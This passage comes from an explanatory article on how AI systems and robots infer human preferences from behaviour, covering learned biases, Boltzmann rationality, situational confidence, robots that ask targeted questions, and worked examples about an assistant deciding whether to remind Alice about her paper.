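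| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learns biases, some rewards known | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learns biases, starts near optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learns biases, neither assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Learning the biases helped only when the program also made one of the extra assumptions. Without either, it predicted moves best but learned almost nothing useful about what the person wanted. It had found a planner and a set of rewards that predicted moves in combination, but neither was very informative on its own, as one would expect from Christiano's argument.

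The neural network itself was a weakness. When the person was unbiased and their choices contained no random noise, an exact calculation that assumed the person acted optimally earned 98.1 per cent of the possible reward, while the learned planners earned about 87 per cent. The exact calculation also did better with every biased person whose choices were free of noise. Noise hurt the exact calculation far more than bias did, reducing its score to 8.7 per cent for some types of person.

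In these grids, though, misunderstanding a person's biases lowers the score only a little. The score depends mainly on finding the square with the highest reward, and a biased person who eventually reaches that square still reveals where it is. The wrong model would have scored worse in a test where people regularly settled for the wrong thing.

### Shah's later view

In a 2020 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Shah said the gains from learning biases were small. He had expected known rewards to help much more than they did. He had also come to think that Boltzmann rationality is a fairly reasonable model, except when people make the same mistake repeatedly.

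Shah was not convinced that the paper would matter for aligning highly capable AI. He preferred a system that combines many sources of information and checks its plans with the user. If asked to design a city, it might read about urban planning, survey future residents and explain its choices so that the user could object. He thought watching people should provide well under a fifth of what such a system learns.

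The assumption that some rewards are known is realistic in a few settings. Filan mentioned experiments that pay people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so the researcher knows that a rational participant should value them twice as much as one. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players, who can be assumed to want to win the game. Economists could therefore infer how servers thought each kind of serve affected their chances. But a player's errors on court may be little help in predicting how they choose a pension, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

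Preferences are also easier to identify in some simple decisions. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, studied yes-or-no choices made under uncertainty, where the preference is a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. A doctor who treats patients whenever the chance of illness is above 10 per cent regards a missed illness as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If every diagnosis were nearly certain, doctors with very different trade-offs would make the same decisions. Laidlaw and Russell proved that more uncertain decisions make the trade-off easier to identify, and can reveal it exactly even when the person doesn't decide optimally.

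### People who are still finding out what they like

Shah and colleagues' method doesn't allow for people who are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers best. What a program can infer from this person's choices depends on how they learn.

A person's average loss from not choosing the best option may shrink towards zero as they make more choices. A program can then find their favourite by assuming it is whatever they chose last. If the program acts on this guess, its total loss will exceed the person's by at most the value of one choice. But it can't learn how much they like anything else. If someone watches only thrillers, the program can't tell whether they hate comedies or like them just as much, however many thrillers they watch.

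They may instead follow the Boltzmann formula, based on their current estimates of what they like, with these estimates approaching the truth. They will then keep watching an occasional comedy, so a program can count all their past choices and infer the values from them. The paper proves limits on the error of this method, which becomes more accurate as choices accumulate.

Suppose a viewer experiments with 20 thrillers and 20 comedies, then chooses thrillers four times as often as comedies. With β = 1, the true advantage of thrillers is 1.39. After 100 further films, the program estimates it at 0.92 because it still counts the first 40. After 1,000 further films, the estimate is 1.32.

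The proof requires the program to have the value of β and data in which every option is chosen at least once. The guarantee is weak for options people rarely choose. The researchers also concede that the Boltzmann formula is not a realistic model of limited human reasoning, since a person would have to estimate every value perfectly to follow it.

### Learning less when nothing fits

A program that can't learn the right model of a person may still detect that its model is failing. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had a robot estimate β from a person's actions instead of fixing it in advance. They call this estimate situational confidence. If none of the preferences the robot considers can explain an action well, the estimate is low and the robot learns little from that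 action.

Suppose a robot carrying a cup thinks its owner might want either a short route or a low one. The owner pushes its arm sideways to keep the cup away from a laptop, a concern the robot doesn't know about. Compared with leaving the arm alone, the push is worth −2 to someone who wants a short route and −3 to someone who wants a low one. With β fixed at 2 and even odds at the start, the robot becomes 88 per cent sure that the owner wants a short route, only because that explanation is less bad than the other. If the robot can choose β, the value that makes the push most likely is 0 under either explanation, so the odds stay even.

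Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot's low confidence doesn't show what is wrong. The robot may not have considered the right preference, or it may have the wrong model of how people act on their preferences. A robot that considers many possible preferences also needs many varied examples before it can tell that none of those preferences fits.

A more serious limitation of the method is that the wrong explanation fits well in most of the cases described earlier. Indifference predicts late replies, enjoyment predicts 99 days of dull work, and a taste for tea predicts what someone drinks when the coffee machine is broken. A program would assign high confidence to all three explanations. The method is more useful when none of the program's explanations fits the behaviour, as when Alice finally wrote her paper on the ninth day.

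### Keeping several explanations open

A program can also consider several behavioural models at once, as Evans and colleagues' program did with different kinds of discounting, so it doesn't have to choose one before it acts. Suppose an assistant can't tell whether Alice is procrastinating over a paper she cares about or simply doesn't care about it. The table shows how good or bad two actions would be for her.

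| | She cares | She doesn't care |
|---|---|---|
| Remind her about the paper | 10 | −1 |
| Take the paper off her list | −20 | 2 |

If the two explanations are equally likely, a reminder is worth 4.5 on average and taking the paper off the list is worth −9. The reminder is the better choice unless the chance that she cares is below 9 per cent. An assistant that assumed people never procrastinate would have put that chance close to zero after six days and taken the paper off her list.

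This only helps if one of the models is roughly right. If they all predict the same behaviour, watching Alice for longer won't change their relative odds, and what the assistant does will depend on its starting assumptions. A program may also be able to avoid doubtful comparisons, for example by ranking response times only within similar groups. Otherwise, it needs a new kind of evidence, and the obvious way to get it is to ask the person.

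### Robots that say what they are unsure about

A system that asks people questions has to ask about the right thing. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup by moving its arm. The teacher always keeps the cup upright but moves it past a laptop at varying distances. They may not care how close the cup gets to the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about the laptop.

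Their model gives each feature of the task its own β, which represents how much attention the teacher paid to it. As with the tea drinker, behaviour reveals only the product of β and the strength of the preference, so a product near zero could mean that the teacher paid little attention to the feature or had little preference about it. The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations and uses a language model to discard those that are unlikely to matter. It then says what it is uncertain about, such as how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations.

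Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. They gave new demonstrations either with no guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, or after hearing which feature the robot was unsure about. The table shows how the new demonstrations changed the quality of the learned reward function, on a scale where the best and worst movements are 1 point apart.

| Before the new demonstrations | Average change |
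|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Robot showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Robot named the feature | +0.021 |

Without an explanation, the extra teaching made the result slightly worse. People who watched the robot often misidentified what it had failed to learn. The explanation helped only because the robot assumed that people were concentrating on the feature it had named. When the researchers removed this assumption and gave all the demonstrations equal weight, the change was −0.017. When they applied the assumption in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed by a statistically significant amount. So the main benefit of naming the feature may have been that it changed how the robot interpreted the demonstrations that followed.

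### Choosing between two movements

Repeating a demonstration is hard work for someone who struggled with it the first time. In a later paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows people two movements and asks which they prefer. It keeps what it learned about features the teacher demonstrated carefully, discards its conclusions about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant objects don't matter. It then picks the questions that should most reduce its remaining uncertainty.

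In simulations, the reward the robot recovered after five questions was on average 13.0 per cent better than with the standard method, which keeps all its conclusions from the demonstrations. The advantage was 11.3 per cent after ten questions. The largest advantage in any condition was 30.8 per cent, after four questions. If the robot wrongly decided that someone had neglected a feature, it discarded good information and began at a disadvantage.

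A study with another 12 people tested the targeted questions with and without an explanation of what to focus on. Both the targeting and the explanations significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the perceived workload. People who answered questions after an explanation reported much less physical effort than those in the earlier study who had demonstrated movements after one (3.8 against 31.7), but their overall workload was not significantly lower.

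These conditions are favourable because the experimenters told participants what the robot should do, such as keep the mug upright, and told the robot which feature its earlier teaching had left out. People at home have their own preferences, which they may not have thought through, and a robot there has to work out for itself what it missed.

Focused questions also omit information about priorities, because someone who attends only to the distance from the laptop can't show how much it matters compared with keeping the cup upright. In simulations with one neglected feature, the robot's performance peaked after a few such questions and then declined. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot becomes more certain, but they haven't tested when to do this.

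### Answers need a behavioural model too

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies when a system asks people what they want, because answers are also behaviour. Christiano's table would include a person's reply to every possible question, and someone would still have to decide which replies to believe. A program that asks questions needs an assumption about how people answer, for instance that they understand the question, know what they want and say so honestly.

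That is a smaller assumption than a complete model of how people act, and it is often reasonable. A one-sentence note saying that an email wasn't urgent corrected most of what recipients had misread. But answers have their own biases. People may say what sounds good, as some seem to do about the news they want to read, or approve of a robot hand because they can't see that it has missed the object.

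Suppose the assistant asks Alice whether she still cares about her paper, and the interruption is worth −1 to her. If she answers truthfully, the assistant can remind her when she cares and take the paper off her list when she doesn't, which is worth 6 on average. With the interruption included, asking is worth 5, slightly more than the 4.5 from reminding her without asking.

Now suppose that if Alice doesn't care, she still says yes half the time because she would be embarrassed to admit it. The assistant will then send some pointless reminders, which lowers the value of asking to 4.25. The assistant would do better to remind her without asking. An assistant that took every answer as truthful would still think asking was worthwhile, and after a yes it would be certain that she cared, when the true probability is 67 per cent.
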